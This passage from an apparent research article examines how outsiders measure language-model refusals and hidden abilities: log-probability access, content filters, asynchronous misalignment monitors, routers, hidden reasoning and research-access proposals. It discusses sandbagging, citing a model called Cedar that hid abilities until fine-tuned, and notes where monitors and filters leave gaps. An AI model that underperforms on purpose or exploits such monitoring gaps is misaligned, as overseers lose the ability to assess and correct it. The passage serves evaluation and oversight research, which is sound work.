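| Top-20 log-probabilities | Kainan and Zychlinski's first-token classifier; the refusal score when refusal is likely; approximate entropy; log-probability tracking | Google's models and some hosts of open-weight models |
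| Full logits | Park and colleagues' refusal margin; linear probes on the final hidden state; ALE, given both versions of a model | Open-weight models on the researcher's own hardware |
| Activations | Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal; entropy in the middle layers; deception probes; restored refusals, if the researcher can also edit the activations | Open-weight models |
| Fine-tuning | Taylor and colleagues' training on one correct demonstration | Open-weight models and some commercial ones |

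Wang and colleagues' near-refusals don't fit neatly into one row, because measuring them can also depend on whether the researcher can write the beginning of the model's answer. According to O'Reilly's article, Anthropic stopped allowing this with its Claude 4.6 models.

The last row matters most for sandbagging, which text, log-probabilities and probes can all fail to reveal. OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but its reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model. An ordinary customer who suspects that GPT-6 Astra is hiding an ability therefore can't use the method that exposed Cedar, and also can't check whether the model's token probabilities resemble those of a weaker model.

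Anyone can still run these experiments on open-weight models, but the findings may not carry over to closed ones, since entropy and harm signals differed even among the open models in the earlier cases. A result from Llama is a reason to run the same test on GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders currently can't do.

### Safeguards and reasoning that log-probabilities leave out

Companies also run other systems alongside their models that can stop an answer. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on Azure includes sample responses with results from a content filter. The filter checks the prompt for hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and attempted jailbreaks, and it also checks the model's answer. Its results are in separate fields from the text and the log-probabilities because they come from the filter, not the model.

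Suppose a filter blocks a share b of a set of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share r of those that get through. The share that fail is

R = b + (1 − b)r

With b = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the system stops 90 per cent of the requests, although the model refuses only half of those it receives. If the company relaxed the filter so that b fell to 0.6, and the model still refused half of what it received, R would fall to 80 per cent even though the model's log-probabilities had not changed. Someone who had only the text might think the model had refused requests that the filter blocked.

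Since June 2026, OpenAI has let developers request moderation scores for the prompt and the answer in the same response as the text, and see which of their requests it has blocked. Researchers should save this information with every result because it can help distinguish a blocked request from a refusal. The scores come from a separate moderation system and cannot replace the model's own probabilities.

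For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour that can stop a conversation for review. It works asynchronously, so the model may already have begun to comply when the conversation stops. Counting this as a refusal would make the model look safer than it is. In October, OpenAI added a review feature for agents in which a model approves or denies requests to use tools. If the reviewing model blocks a harmful action, a researcher cannot tell from this whether the agent itself would have held back.

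A router chooses a model for each request. If it sends suspicious prompts to a more cautious model, the log-probabilities for a harmful request and its harmless control may come from different models. The difference between their refusal scores would then partly reflect the router's choice of models. Researchers should at least avoid general model names such as "chat-latest", because OpenAI regularly changes the model behind that name.

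#### Hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In one of Microsoft's examples, 1,792 of the 2,919 tokens GPT-5 produced (61 per cent) were reasoning that the user could not read. Log-probabilities for the visible answer would not cover these tokens, where reasoning models often decide whether to refuse.

O'Reilly's article reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provide only summaries of their own models' reasoning, and that OpenAI requires a government ID to see them. Microsoft warns that a summary may be missing even when the user requests one. It also warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning in other ways may breach its acceptable use policy and lead to suspension, so a safety researcher who tried to recover even the first sentence of a chain of thought could lose access.

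GPT-6.2 makes another common experiment harder to interpret. Researchers often change an earlier turn in a conversation and rerun it to see whether the model's behavior changes. After such an edit, OpenAI's newer interface discards the model's stored reasoning, and the company warns that answers may get worse. A change in refusal could then be due to the edit or to the missing reasoning. To separate the two, the researcher needs a control conversation that also loses the reasoning but keeps the same meaning, such as one with a trivial change of wording.

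### Public release, research access or withholding

O'Reilly's article argues that providers should again give every developer at least the top 20 log-probabilities, including those for the reasoning. It notes that sharing them takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them. Access to these values would help outsiders who track changes to a model.

Publishing the answer's log-probabilities would help the study of refusal less than the article's general case suggests, because whether a reasoning model will refuse is often determined before its answer begins. The log-probabilities of the reasoning would be more useful, but companies can't publish them without revealing the reasoning, which they are even more eager to protect.

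Withholding log-probabilities entirely protects the provider best, but outsiders must then estimate probabilities by sampling answers and counting them. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task. The researchers they interviewed doubted that this would last. Limited access had already led some researchers to drop projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Casper and colleagues went further in a 2024 paper, arguing that access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cedar is good evidence for their position, since the blue team recognised it as a sandbagger only after training it.

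Bucknall and Trager propose a compromise, a research interface for sufficiently trusted people working on relevant projects. It would show output logits, let researchers choose how to sample, and offer fine-tuning, stable versions, and families of related models, such as the same model before and after safety training. Access to related models would let outside researchers use methods like ALE. The proposal leaves open who decides which researchers are trustworthy, and a company has an interest in that decision when the research may embarrass it.

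OpenAI already vets and approves organisations individually for access to GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, and to models that can test whether a software vulnerability is exploitable. These programmes give approved users more capable or less restricted models. They don't provide log-probabilities or activations, but they show that the company can run a service for a limited group.

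A provider could give researchers log-probabilities at every position for a fixed list of, say, 100 refusal and compliance tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Since 100 is far below the hidden dimension, no number of queries would reveal D or more than 100 rows of W. Researchers could then compute low refusal scores exactly and follow a refusal margin through an answer, which they can't do with only the top 20 tokens. These log-probabilities would also be very useful to someone writing jailbreaks, so this access would make more sense for vetted researchers than for the public.

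Researchers would also need to check that the special interface serves the same model as the public one. They could send the same prompts to both interfaces and compare the outputs with Model Equality Testing. If the research version runs without the usual filters, its refusal rate would reflect only the model's behavior, and researchers would have to measure the public service's refusal rate separately.
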